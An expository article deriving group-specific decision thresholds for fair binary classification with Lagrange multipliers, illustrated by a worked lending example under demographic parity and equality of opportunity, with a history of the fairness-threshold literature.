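# Making a classifier fair by shifting its decision threshold with Lagrange multipliers

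## What the method corrects and what it needs

A lender trains a model on past loans to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying. It uses the model as a classifier, which gives each applicant one of two labels, "will repay" or "will not repay", and approves those whose probability is above one half. Even if the estimates are accurate, the lender may approve 60% of the applicants from one group and 38% of those from another, because the groups differ in income, credit history and how often their members repay. If a law or the lender's own policy calls for closer rates, the lender can keep the same model and change the cutoff, raising it somewhat above one half for the group with the higher approval rate and lowering it somewhat below one half for the other.

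When the probability estimates are the true probabilities, no other rule that brings the approval rates equally close makes fewer mistakes. The same holds for the common limits on error rates. With poor estimates, shifting the threshold is only a makeshift fix. The size of each shift comes from a Lagrange multiplier, a number used to solve optimisation problems with constraints.

### Scores and errors

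Let $X$ stand for a person's features (income, debts, years in a job), $Y$ for the label, with $Y=1$ for someone who repays, and $A$ for the group, 0 or 1. The score is

$$\eta(x,a) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a),$$

the probability that the label is 1 for a person with features $x$ in group $a$. Nobody observes $\eta$ itself; a trained model yields an estimate of it, $\hat\eta$. A classifier $f$ turns features and group into a prediction $\hat Y$, and its classification error is $R(f) = P(\hat Y \neq Y)$.

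With no fairness limit, the rule with the fewest expected errors takes two lines to find:

- Predicting 1 for a person with score $\eta$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta$, and predicting 0 is wrong with probability $\eta$.
- So 1 is the better prediction exactly when $1-\eta < \eta$, that is, when $\eta > 1/2$.

Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier. It still makes mistakes. For example, it gives a loan to every applicant with a score of 0.7, and three in ten of them default. Its error is the average of $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$ over the population, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this error as a benchmark for trained models.

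It is also easy to work out what a departure from the rule costs. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, write the error as

$$R(f) = E[\eta] + E[(1-2\eta)\,f],$$

where $f$ is 1 for the people the lender approves and 0 for the rest. Declining everyone gives an error of $E[\eta]$, since each person who would have repaid counts as a mistake. Approving someone with a score of 0.9 then lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.8. Approving someone with a score of 0.52 lowers it by only 0.04. People close to one half are the cheap ones to reclassify, and a threshold that moves away from one half reaches them first.

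### Four criteria and a tolerance

Group fairness criteria require some rate to be equal in the two groups. The literature on optimal thresholds mostly deals with these four:

- Demographic parity compares selection rates. The same share of each group receives the prediction 1: $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0)$.
- Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates. Among people whose label is 1, the same share of each group receives the prediction 1: $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=1)$.
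- Predictive equality compares false positive rates, the same shares among people whose label is 0: $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=0)$.
- Equalized odds demands equality of opportunity and predictive equality together: $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y)$ for both $y=0$ and $y=1$.

One set of decisions can look quite different under each. Here are invented figures for the lender, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

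| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 380 (38%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 540 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 60 (15%) | 60 (10%) |

The disparity $D(f)$ is the rate that the criterion compares for group 1 minus the same rate for group 0. It is 0.22 for demographic parity, 0.10 for equality of opportunity and 0.05 for predictive equality. Equalized odds compares two rates, and Zeng and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps, here 0.10.

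Exact parity can cost a good deal of accuracy, so a lender may settle for a tolerance $\delta$, the largest disparity it allows. With $\delta = 0.05$ the lender in the table already meets the limit for predictive equality and has nothing to correct, whereas under demographic parity it has 17 percentage points to remove. The fair Bayes classifier is the rule with the fewest expected errors among those that stay within the tolerance:

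$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D(f)| \le \delta.$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ brings back exact parity.

### Why correct the output

A developer can make a classifier fairer before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by resampling them, before ordinary training. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing, which includes shifting thresholds, leaves the trained model as it is and changes the decisions made from its scores. Zeng and colleagues point out that disparity can remain after the data are repaired, and that fairness measures are awkward to train against because they are often neither convex nor differentiable in the model's parameters. Shifting thresholds avoids both problems. It also works on a model that somebody else trained, since the decision-maker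 needs only each person's score and group.

Correcting a classifier this late, when the score has already reduced all of a person's features to a single number, does not require extra errors. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that no rule using the features themselves can meet the fairness limit with fewer errors than the best rule using only score and group. Any classifier that meets the limit can be replaced by a rule that uses only score and group. For each applicant, this rule draws at random another person with the same score from the same group, and gives the applicant the decision the classifier would have given that person. The two have the same chance of repaying, so every selection rate and error rate stays the same, and so does the total number of mistakes.

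The argument assumes that the score is the true probability, which is the method's main requirement. Two applicants with the same *estimated* score may have different real chances of repaying, in which case the swap changes the error rates. No choice of thresholds can make up for a score that ranks people badly within a group.

A smaller, technical requirement is that the scores in each group spread out continuously, with no clump of people at a single value, so that the lender can reach any selection rate by moving the cutoff. If many applicants share a score, the optimal rule may have to approve some of them at random.

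### A price on disparity

Without a fairness limit the lender can judge each applicant alone. The limit ties the applicants together: whether to approve one person now depends on how many others in each group get a loan. Lagrange's method unties them again by replacing the limit with a price. Instead of forbidding a disparity above $\delta$, the lender minimises

$$R(f) + t\,D(f),$$

where the multiplier $t$ is the charge, in units of classification error, for each unit of disparity. Take demographic parity with the higher approval rate in group 1. Approving someone from group 1 widens the gap and incurs a charge; approving someone from group 0 narrows it and earns a credit. A borderline applicant from group 1 therefore needs a score somewhat above one half, and one from group 0 can do with less. The group thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$, are the scores at which charge or credit exactly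 balances the expected change in errors.

At $t=0$, both thresholds are one half. As $t$ rises, the disparity falls but errors increase, so the best choice is the smallest $t$ that brings the disparity down to $\delta$. If group 0 has the higher rate, $t$ is negative. This is possible because $|D(f)| \le \delta$ sets both an upper and a lower limit on $D(f)$, and $t$ is the difference between their multipliers. Changing $t$ doesn't require a new model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses $t$ as a single parameter that controls both groups' thresholds.

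Economists would call $t$ a shadow price. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) interprets the multiplier of a fairness limit on a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, in this way, as the change in accuracy per unit change in the limit when the change is very small. If $t = 0.05$, tightening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the classification error by about 0.0005, or five more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. This estimate is reliable only for small changes. Zeng and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance, so removing each further point of disparity adds at least as much error as removing the one before it.

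### Where the method comes from

Separate cutoffs for different groups are older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the American debate over educational and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Thorndike argued that fair selection might require different thresholds in two groups. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and three years later Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds. Work on such definitions then nearly stopped. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would fail if the groups repaid at different rates. They showed how to adjust any trained score afterwards to reach exact parity, with one threshold per group for equality of opportunity and sometimes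 a randomised pair of thresholds for equalized odds. They tested this on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender who breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so the cutoff without a fairness constraint is 0.82 rather than 0.5. A single credit-score cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equality of opportunity across four racial groups kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

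Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, arrived at group thresholds by studying pretrial detention, where the label is a violent crime and a prediction of 1 means jail. Demographic parity requires detaining the same share of defendants in both groups. The safest way to do this is to detain the riskiest people in each group, which means setting a cutoff per group. They proved that predictive equality also leads to group cutoffs, but gave no formula for them. They also pointed out that group thresholds no longer hold everyone to the same standard, as a single threshold does. This paper and the previous one dealt with exact parity. Menon and Williamson, in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017 preprint, published 2018), extended the analysis to approximate parity, using a trade-off parameter that they related to Lagrange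 multipliers. They covered both rules that may use the group and rules that may not.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) gave an explicit threshold for equality of opportunity, with the multiplier defined by a solvable equation, in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, which later papers cite under its original date of 2019. Readers who follow the citations should go to the originals, because Zeng and colleagues swap two credits in their introduction. They credit this paper with demographic parity and Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, with equality of opportunity. Schreuder and Chzhen actually treat demographic parity, for classifiers that may decline to decide. The comparison table in the same introduction has both papers right.

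### The order of work

The lender first chooses a fairness criterion and a tolerance. The choice depends on what the lender owes to whom, which can't be settled by a formula. The lender then finds out whether it may use an applicant's group when making the decision. If it may not, the cutoff has to vary with the applicant's features instead.

The lender then fits the score on past loans with known outcomes, checking the accuracy of the probabilities within each group as carefully as the overall error. Next, it estimates the group shares and the multiplier from a calibration sample, which is data kept out of training. The lender must record each person's group in this sample, but not necessarily their outcome. Chzhen and colleagues estimate the multiplier from unlabelled data, using the fitted score in place of the missing labels. Finally, the lender applies the thresholds to fresh cases with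 known outcomes and measures the disparity and the error, because the disparity can exceed the tolerance on the next thousand applicants even if the multiplier brings it exactly to the tolerance on the calibration sample.

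## Deriving the shifted threshold for equal selection rates

Suppose a lender draws 60% of its applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 0. Scores are uniform (every score in the range is equally common) from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. The average applicant therefore repays with probability 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group 1 and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group 0, so the disparity in selection rates is 0.25. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is 0.7125. These scores are simpler than real ones so that a reader can check every step of the derivation by hand.

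### From a price to a cutoff

The error formula $R(f) = E[\eta] + E[(1-2\eta)f]$ is a sum over applicants: each approval changes the expected number of mistakes by $1-2\eta$, whoever else gets a loan. The disparity is a sum of the same kind. The selection rate of group $a$ is the proportion of all applicants who both belong to group $a$ and get a loan, divided by the group share $p_a$. Subtracting group 0's rate from group 1's gives

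$$D(f) = E[w\,f], \qquad w = \frac{2a-1}{p_a}.$$

The factor $2a-1$ equals $+1$ in group 1 and $-1$ in group 0. In the example, $w$ is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, for an applicant from group 1 and $-1/0.4 = -2.5$ for an applicant from group 0. Zeng and colleagues call a disparity with this kind of formula linear, and most of their theory requires only this property.

Now charge $t$ for each unit of disparity and add the two formulas:

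$$R(f) + t\,D(f) = E[\eta] + E\big[(1 - 2\eta + t w)\,f\big].$$

The lender's decisions have no effect on $E[\eta]$. The other term is an average in which each approved applicant counts for $1-2\eta+tw$ and each declined applicant counts for zero. The lender makes this average as small as possible by treating each person separately: it approves exactly those for whom $1-2\eta+tw$ is negative. Solving for the score gives the rule

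$$\text{predict 1 when}\quad \eta > \frac12 + \frac{t w}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{(2a-1)\,t}{2p_a},$$

or, written as two cutoffs,

$$\theta_1 = \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_1}, \qquad \theta_0 = \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_0}.$$

The lender could choose any rule, including one that selects applicants by postcode. The optimal rule is a score cutoff for each group because $1-2\eta+tw$ depends only on an applicant's score and group.

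In the example, $\theta_1 = 0.5 + t/1.2$ and $\theta_0 = 0.5 - t/0.8$. The selection rates are $(1-\theta_1)/0.8$ and $(0.8-\theta_0)/0.8$. They are equal when $\theta_1 - \theta_0 = 0.2$, which gives $t = 0.096$ and cutoffs of $\theta_1 = 0.58$ and $\theta_0 = 0.38$. The lender then approves 52.5% of each group, and accuracy falls from 0.7125 to 0.7005.

Out of every 1,000 applicants, 120 get a different decision. Sixty people from group 1, with scores between 0.50 and 0.58, lose a loan. Their average score is 0.54, so each denial adds an average of 0.08 expected mistakes, or 4.8 for all sixty. Sixty people from group 0, with scores between 0.38 and 0.50, gain a loan. Their average score is 0.44, so each approval adds an average of 0.12 expected mistakes, or 7.2 for all sixty. The total is 12 extra expected mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

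Corollary 4.3 of Zeng and colleagues misprints the shift as $(2a-1)t/p_a$. The denominator should be $2p_a$, and the 2 does appear in their general rule (equation 4.4) and in the same corollary's definition of $t$. With $t = 0.096$, the misprinted formula moves the cutoffs to 0.66 and 0.26, and the lender approves 42.5% of group 1 and 67.5% of group 0, so the gap is as wide as it was at the start but in the other direction. The 2 is also missing from the estimated threshold in their resampling algorithm, but the algorithm still arrives at the right cutoffs because it searches for whatever $t$ produces the right disparity. The $t$ it finds is half the true multiplier. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, an earlier paper by the same three people (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), has the correct $2p_a$, as do Sharma and colleagues.

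Many models output log-odds instead of probabilities, and Sakata and Fukuchi write the same rule for them in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. The cutoff becomes $\log\frac{p_1+t}{p_1-t}$ for group 1 and $\log\frac{p_0-t}{p_0+t}$ for group 0. With the numbers above, an applicant in group 1 needs repayment odds of at least 0.696/0.504, or about 1.38 to 1, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.58.

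### Why the smaller group's threshold moves further

Group 0's cutoff moved by 0.12 and group 1's by 0.08 because the groups differ in size. Among 1,000 applicants, 400 belong to group 0 and 600 to group 1. One more approval in group 0 raises that group's selection rate by 1/400, while one fewer approval in group 1 lowers its rate by 1/600. Each changed decision in the smaller group closes more of the gap, which justifies a larger increase in expected mistakes.

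At the optimum, reducing the disparity adds the same number of expected mistakes per unit in either group. Turning down an applicant from group 1 with a score of 0.58 adds 0.16 expected mistakes, and changing that group's selection rate by a full unit takes 600 such decisions, which gives $0.16 \times 600 = 96$. Approving an applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.38 adds 0.24, and a full unit takes 400 such decisions, which gives $0.24 \times 400 = 96$. Ninety-six mistakes per 1,000 applicants is an error of 0.096, which is $t$. If reducing the disparity added fewer mistakes in one group, the lender could close a little more of the gap there and a little less in the other group, and make fewer mistakes for the same disparity.

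Other ways of reaching parity are easy to compare, since in this example any two cutoffs 0.2 apart give equal selection rates:

| Cutoff, group 1 | Cutoff, group 0 | Common selection rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 37.5% | 0.0300 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 62.5% | 0.0200 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 0.0125 |
| 0.58 | 0.38 | 52.5% | 0.0120 |

Putting the whole correction on one group loses a lot of accuracy, because the lender has to reclassify people whose scores are far from one half while leaving borderline cases in the other group alone. Splitting the shift evenly is nearly as good as the optimum. The groups' shares of applicants matter more when they are very unequal. If group 0 made up only 5% of applicants, with the same score distributions, parity would need $t = 0.019$, which would lower group 0's cutoff to 0.31 but raise the large group's only to 0.51.

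The smaller group's cutoff shifts further, but that group has fewer people in each slice of scores. In the example these two effects cancel exactly, so sixty people gain loans, sixty lose them, and the lender still makes 525 loans per 1,000 applicants. This depends on the scores being equally dense in the two groups. If far more people in group 1 had scores just above one half than people in group 0 had just below it, the lender would make fewer loans overall.

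### Why the priced problem solves the real one

The lender wanted the fewest errors subject to a limit on disparity. It has solved a different problem, in which disparity has a price and no limit. Two inequalities connect them. Suppose that at some price $t \ge 0$ the cutoff rule $f_t$ has a disparity of exactly $\delta$, and let $g$ be any other rule whose disparity is at most $\delta$. Then

$$R(f_t) + t\delta \;\le\; R(g) + t\,D(g) \;\le\; R(g) + t\delta.$$

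The left-hand inequality holds because $f_t$ minimizes the Lagrangian over all rules. The right-hand one holds because $g$ stays within the limit and $t \ge 0$. Cancelling $t\delta$ leaves $R(f_t) \le R(g)$. Since $g$ can be any rule within the tolerance, including one that ignores the scores or tosses coins, no such rule makes fewer mistakes than $f_t$. If group 0 has the higher selection rate, the same argument works with the groups swapped and a negative $t$.

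Statisticians call this result the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. Neyman and Pearson published the original lemma, for hypothesis tests, in 1933. A test rejects a hypothesis when the observation falls in a chosen set, and the probability of a false alarm cannot exceed a fixed limit. Adding a possible observation to the set raises both the false-alarm probability and the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is wrong. The most powerful test includes the observations that add the most power per unit of false-alarm probability, up to the limit.

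In lending, applicants take the place of observations. Approving someone adds $2\eta-1$ to expected accuracy and uses $w$ of the disparity budget. The generalized lemma is necessary because $w$ is negative in group 0, where an approval restores some of the budget. It also allows several budgets at once. Zeng and colleagues built their account of fair classification on this lemma. They also use it to show that if an applicant has zero probability of falling exactly on a cutoff, any other optimal rule makes the same decisions as $f_t$ with probability one.

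The two inequalities use no derivatives and don't even require $R$ and $D$ to be linear. Everett made this point about multipliers in general in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), where he calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may not find one. The lender still needs to know whether some value of the multiplier brings the disparity to exactly $\delta$.

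### Finding the price

Raising $t$ raises the cutoff for group 1 and lowers the cutoff for group 0. Group 1's selection rate can only fall and group 0's can only rise, so the disparity never goes up. In the example it falls in a straight line,

$$D(f_t) = 0.25 - 2.604\,t,$$

until $t$ reaches 0.4 and the cutoff for group 0 reaches zero.

As $t$ rises, an applicant from group 1 with a score $\eta$ above one half loses the loan when $t$ reaches $p_1(2\eta-1)$, and an applicant from group 0 with a score below one half gains one when $t$ passes $p_0(1-2\eta)$. For example, the decision switches at $t = 0.06$ for a score of 0.55 in group 1 and at $t = 0.04$ for a score of 0.45 in group 0. Nobody else's decision changes at any positive $t$, and nobody switches back. Zeng and colleagues use this argument to prove that the disparity never rises with $t$, and their proof covers every linear measure.

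If the scores are continuously distributed, the disparity also falls continuously as $t$ rises. It is zero or negative by the time $t$ reaches the smaller group's share. At that point, if group 0 is smaller, its cutoff is zero and everyone in it gets a loan; if group 1 is smaller, its cutoff is one and nobody in it gets a loan. In either case, group 1 can't have the higher rate. The disparity must therefore equal $\delta$ at some $t$ between zero and the smaller group's share, and the lender can find that $t$ by repeatedly halving the interval. Sharma and colleagues search from zero up to the larger group's share, a wider interval than necessary.

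The smaller group's share is therefore also an upper bound on the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed. If group 0 makes up 5% of applicants, removing a percentage point of disparity never lowers accuracy by more than 0.05 percentage points, whatever the scores look like. The bound is low because few people are affected, but the mistakes fall mostly on the small group.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the example requires $0.25 - 2.604\,t = 0.05$, so $t = 0.0768$. The cutoffs are 0.564 for group 1 and 0.404 for group 0, and the lender approves 54.5% of group 1 and 49.5% of group 0. Accuracy is 0.7048, about 0.0077 below the maximum.

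The correct multiplier is zero when the Bayes classifier is already within the tolerance, since no rule makes fewer mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.3, the lender in the example would keep both cutoffs at one half. Menon and Williamson describe this as a part of the trade-off curve where increasing fairness adds no mistakes. This part is long when group membership is hard to predict from the scores.

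Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, reach the same conclusion by keeping the multipliers for the upper and lower limits on $D(f)$ separate. At the optimum, at most one multiplier is positive, and a positive multiplier means that the disparity is exactly at the corresponding limit. So either the Bayes classifier meets the limits and both multipliers are zero, or the best rule uses the whole tolerance. If a lender sets $\delta = 0.05$ and the Bayes classifier's disparity is larger than that, the best rule will have a disparity of exactly 0.05. A lender that needs a safety margin has to set a smaller $\delta$.

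Values of $t$ above 0.096 don't help this lender, because they widen the gap again, now in favour of group 0, and add mistakes. The useful values run from zero to 0.096, which gives exact parity. The lender misses nothing by trying only these values, since Sharma and colleagues proved that every rule on the trade-off curve (every rule that no other rule beats on both error and disparity) minimises $R(f)+tD(f)$ for some $t$.

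### The dual problem

A single minimisation can replace the separate cases and the search. At a given price $t$, the lender approves only the people for whom $2\eta-1-tw$ is positive, so the lowest possible value of $R(f)+tD(f)$ is

$$E[\eta] - E\big[\max(0,\; 2\eta - 1 - t w)\big].$$

Any rule within the tolerance has $t\,D(f) \le \delta|t|$, whether $t$ is positive or negative. Its error must therefore satisfy

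$$R(f) \;\ge\; E[\eta] - H(t), \qquad H(t) = E\big[\max(0,\; 2\eta-1-tw)\big] + \delta|t|.$$

Each value of $t$ gives a lower bound on the error, and the $t$ that minimises $H$ gives the highest bound. In optimisation, finding this $t$ is called the dual problem.

$H$ is easy to minimise because it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. It is convex because each applicant contributes the larger of zero and a straight line in $t$, and both averaging these convex functions and adding $\delta|t|$ preserve convexity. For positive $t$, the slope of $H$ is $\delta - D(f_t)$, which is zero exactly where the disparity equals the tolerance. At $t=0$, the term $\delta|t|$ creates a kink, with a slope of $-D(f_0)-\delta$ on the left and $-D(f_0)+\delta$ on the right. If the Bayes classifier's disparity is within the tolerance, $H$ does not decrease in either direction from $t=0$,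 so the minimum is there and the classifier needs no correction.

For the example lender,

$$H(t) = 0.75\,(1-\theta_1)^2 + 0.5\,(0.8-\theta_0)^2 + \delta t$$

for $t$ between 0 and 0.4. With $\delta = 0.05$ the minimum is at $t = 0.0768$, where $H = 0.2248$. The average score is 0.52, so the floor is 0.2952, and this is exactly the error of the rule with cutoffs 0.564 and 0.404. The floor and the best rule meet, as they always do when some price brings the disparity to the limit. A poor guess at the price is still informative. At $t = 0.05$ the floor is 0.2942, which tells the lender that no rule within the tolerance can beat its own by more than about 0.001. It would know this without ever having found the best $t$.

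$H$ depends only on scores, groups and group shares, so estimating the multiplier doesn't require labels. Denis and colleagues derive the dual, including the tolerance term, for any number of classes. With three or more classes, the rule shifts each class's score by a group-specific amount and picks the class with the highest shifted score.

Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, minimises the same kind of function for exact parity, using stochastic gradient descent. The paper's weights are $1-p_1$ for group 1 and $-p_1$ for group 0, instead of the $1/p_1$ and $-1/p_0$ used above. The multiplier changes to match, so for exact parity in the example it is 0.4 instead of 0.096, while the cutoffs are still 0.58 and 0.38. In Menon and Williamson's notation, with their fairness cost parameter set to group 1's share, the multiplier is 0.2. A multiplier from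 one paper can't be used in another paper's formula without checking the weights. Only the version with $w = (2a-1)/p_a$ and the plain error rate gives a multiplier in units of error per unit of disparity.

### What a tighter tolerance costs

The example lender can tighten its tolerance step by step, from 0.25, where the limit has no effect, to exact parity:

| Tolerance | $t$ | Cutoffs (group 1, group 0) | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Extra mistakes per 10,000 |
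|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.0192 | 0.516, 0.476 | 60.5%, 40.5% | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.0384 | 0.532, 0.452 | 58.5%, 43.5% | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.0576 | 0.548, 0.428 | 56.5%, 46.5% | 43 |
| 0.05 | 0.0768 | 0.564, 0.404 | 54.5%, 49.5% | 77 |
| 0 | 0.0960 | 0.580, 0.380 | 52.5%, 52.5% | 120 |

Removing the first five percentage points of disparity adds about 5 mistakes per 10,000 decisions, while removing the last five adds 43. In this example, the lost accuracy is $0.192\,(0.25-\delta)^2$, and it grows at a rate of $0.384\,(0.25-\delta)$ as the tolerance $\delta$ shrinks. This rate equals $t$.

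That the multiplier is the marginal cost follows from the same kind of argument as before. Write $T(\delta)$ for the lowest error possible at tolerance $\delta$ and $t(\delta)$ for the price that achieves it, and compare a tight tolerance $\delta_1$ with a looser one, $\delta_2$. At the price $t(\delta_1)$, the best rule for the tight tolerance has the lowest priced total, so it can't do worse than the best rule for the loose one:

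$$T(\delta_1) + t(\delta_1)\,\delta_1 \le T(\delta_2) + t(\delta_1)\,\delta_2.$$

At the price $t(\delta_2)$ the comparison goes the other way. Rearranging both gives an inequality that Zeng and colleagues prove by a longer route:

$$t(\delta_2)\,(\delta_2-\delta_1) \;\le\; T(\delta_1)-T(\delta_2) \;\le\; t(\delta_1)\,(\delta_2-\delta_1).$$

Tightening the tolerance raises the error by at least the old multiplier times the change in tolerance, and at most the new multiplier times that change. In the example, going from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the multiplier from 0.0768 to 0.0806, so the extra error must lie between 0.00077 and 0.00081. The actual increase is 0.00079. Over a larger change, an estimate from the current multiplier can be far too low. At a tolerance of 0.20 the multiplier is 0.0192, and multiplying it by the remaining 0.20 gives an estimate of 38 more mistakes per 10,000 for exact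 parity, but the actual increase is 115.

Sakata and Fukuchi show that the accuracy gained by loosening the tolerance equals the sum of $|2\eta-1|$ over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the number of applicants. If the example lender relaxes exact parity to a tolerance of 0.05, 24 of every 1,000 decisions change. Twelve applicants from group 1, with scores just below 0.58, are now approved, which avoids 0.144 expected mistakes each. Twelve from group 0, with scores just above 0.38, are now denied, which avoids 0.216 each. The total is 4.3 fewer expected mistakes per 1,000 applicants, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

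The lowest error rises faster as the tolerance shrinks because the lender first reclassifies the people it is least sure about, then has to reclassify people it is more and more sure about. The curve of lowest error against tolerance is therefore convex, with a flat slope where the tolerance first begins to constrain the lender and the steepest slope at exact parity.

We can also prove convexity without using cutoffs. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and uses the Bayes classifier on heads and the exact-parity rule on tails. This mixture has a disparity of 0.125 and an accuracy of 0.7065, both halfway between the values for the two rules. The lender could choose the mixture, so the best rule for a tolerance of 0.125 must be at least as accurate, and its accuracy is in fact higher, at 0.7095. The same argument holds for any two points on the curve and any bias of the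 coin, so the curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

The curve is straight, however, in a case that Menon and Williamson work out, where the features determine both the label and the group. Every score is then 0 or 1, so no applicant is borderline. Each change to the Bayes classifier's decisions adds one full mistake, and the error rises in a straight line from the point where the limit begins to bind. The slope of that line is the largest possible, equal to the smaller group's share of the applicants. When Menon and Williamson replace these scores with ones that rise gradually, the curve bends. How much error a lender adds by removing the first few points of disparity therefore depends on how many of its applicants are borderline.

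Menon and Williamson warn that their convexity result holds for the difference between selection rates but not for the ratio. American employment guidelines use the ratio. Under their 80% rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the other group's is a warning sign. A limit on the ratio still leads to one cutoff per group, but if a lender tightens that limit in equal steps, a step may reduce performance by less than the one before.

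## Choosing the criterion and finding its thresholds

Demographic parity compares groups' approval rates among all applicants, equality of opportunity among those who would repay, and predictive equality among those who would not. The lender doesn't know who would repay when it decides, but it knows each applicant's probability of repaying, which is enough to find the best cutoffs.

### From weights to cutoffs

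The derivation for demographic parity used only the fact that the disparity is linear, $D(f) = E[w\,f]$, with a weight $w$ that doesn't depend on the lender's decisions. The weight may depend on a person's features as well as group, and for every linear disparity the best rule at price $t$ is

$$\text{predict 1 when}\quad \eta > \frac12 + \frac{t\,w(x,a)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side can vary within a group. If a lender wants equal approval rates only among rural applicants, $w$ is zero for applicants in towns, so their cutoff stays at one half. Rural applicants get a cutoff above one half in one group and below it in the other.

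A single cutoff per group requires more structure. Zeng and colleagues call a disparity bilinear when its weight is a straight-line function of the score within each group, $w = s_a\eta + b_a$. Collecting the terms in $\eta$ then gives

$$\theta_a = \frac{1+b_a t}{2-s_a t},$$

as long as the denominator is positive.

Equality of opportunity uses each group's true positive rate. For group $a$, this is the proportion of all applicants who belong to the group, would repay and get a loan, divided by $p_{a,1}$, the proportion who belong to the group and would repay. An applicant with score $\eta$ would repay with probability $\eta$, so approving that applicant adds $\eta/p_{a,1}$ to the rate, compared with $1/p_a$ under demographic parity. Similarly, the approval adds $(1-\eta)/p_{a,0}$ to the false positive rate.

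| Criterion | Weight $w$ | Cutoff $\theta_a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\dfrac{2a-1}{p_a}$ | $\dfrac12 + \dfrac{(2a-1)t}{2p_a}$ |
| Equality of opportunity | $\dfrac{(2a-1)\,\eta}{p_{a,1}}$ | $\dfrac{p_{a,1}}{2p_{a,1}-(2a-1)t}$ |
| Predictive equality | $\dfrac{(2a-1)(1-\eta)}{p_{a,0}}$ | $\dfrac{p_{a,0}+(2a-1)t}{2p_{a,0}+(2a-1)t}$ |

The shift $tw/2$ is the same for everyone in a group only under demographic parity. Under equality of opportunity, it grows with the score, because this criterion counts only repayers, and a person with a score of 0.9 is much more likely to be one than a person with a score of 0.1. Under predictive equality, it shrinks as the score rises. The rule still gives each group a single score cutoff, because the shifted threshold changes too slowly for a rising score to cross it more than once.

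Rearranging the approval condition for equality of opportunity shows what the multiplier does to the two kinds of mistake:

$$1-\eta \;<\; \eta\left(1 - \frac{(2a-1)\,t}{p_{a,1}}\right).$$

The right-hand side multiplies the chance that a refusal is a mistake by a factor below one in group 1 and above one in group 0, so the lender behaves as if turning away a good borrower from group 0 were worse than turning away one from group 1. Predictive equality reweights bad loans instead of refusals, by the factor $1+(2a-1)t/p_{a,0}$.

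### The example lender under equality of opportunity

In the example with uniform scores, the applicants who would repay make up $p_{1,1} = 0.36$ of the total in group 1 and $p_{0,1} = 0.16$ in group 0. Integrating the score over the approved applicants gives true positive rates of

$$\frac{1-\theta_1^2}{0.96} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.64-\theta_0^2}{0.64}.$$

With both cutoffs at one half, the lender approves 78.1% of the good borrowers in group 1 and 60.9% in group 0. The formulas for the cutoffs become $\theta_1 = 0.36/(0.72-t)$ and $\theta_0 = 0.16/(0.32+t)$, and trying values of $t$ until the two rates agree gives $t \approx 0.0637$. Then $\theta_1$ is 0.549 and $\theta_0$ is 0.417, and the lender approves 72.8% of the good borrowers in each group.

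With this multiplier, the threshold for group 1 is $0.5 + 0.088\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is the applicant's score. An applicant with a score of 0.54 falls just short of the threshold, which is 0.548 at that score. An applicant with a score of 0.9 is well above it, even though the threshold rises to 0.580.

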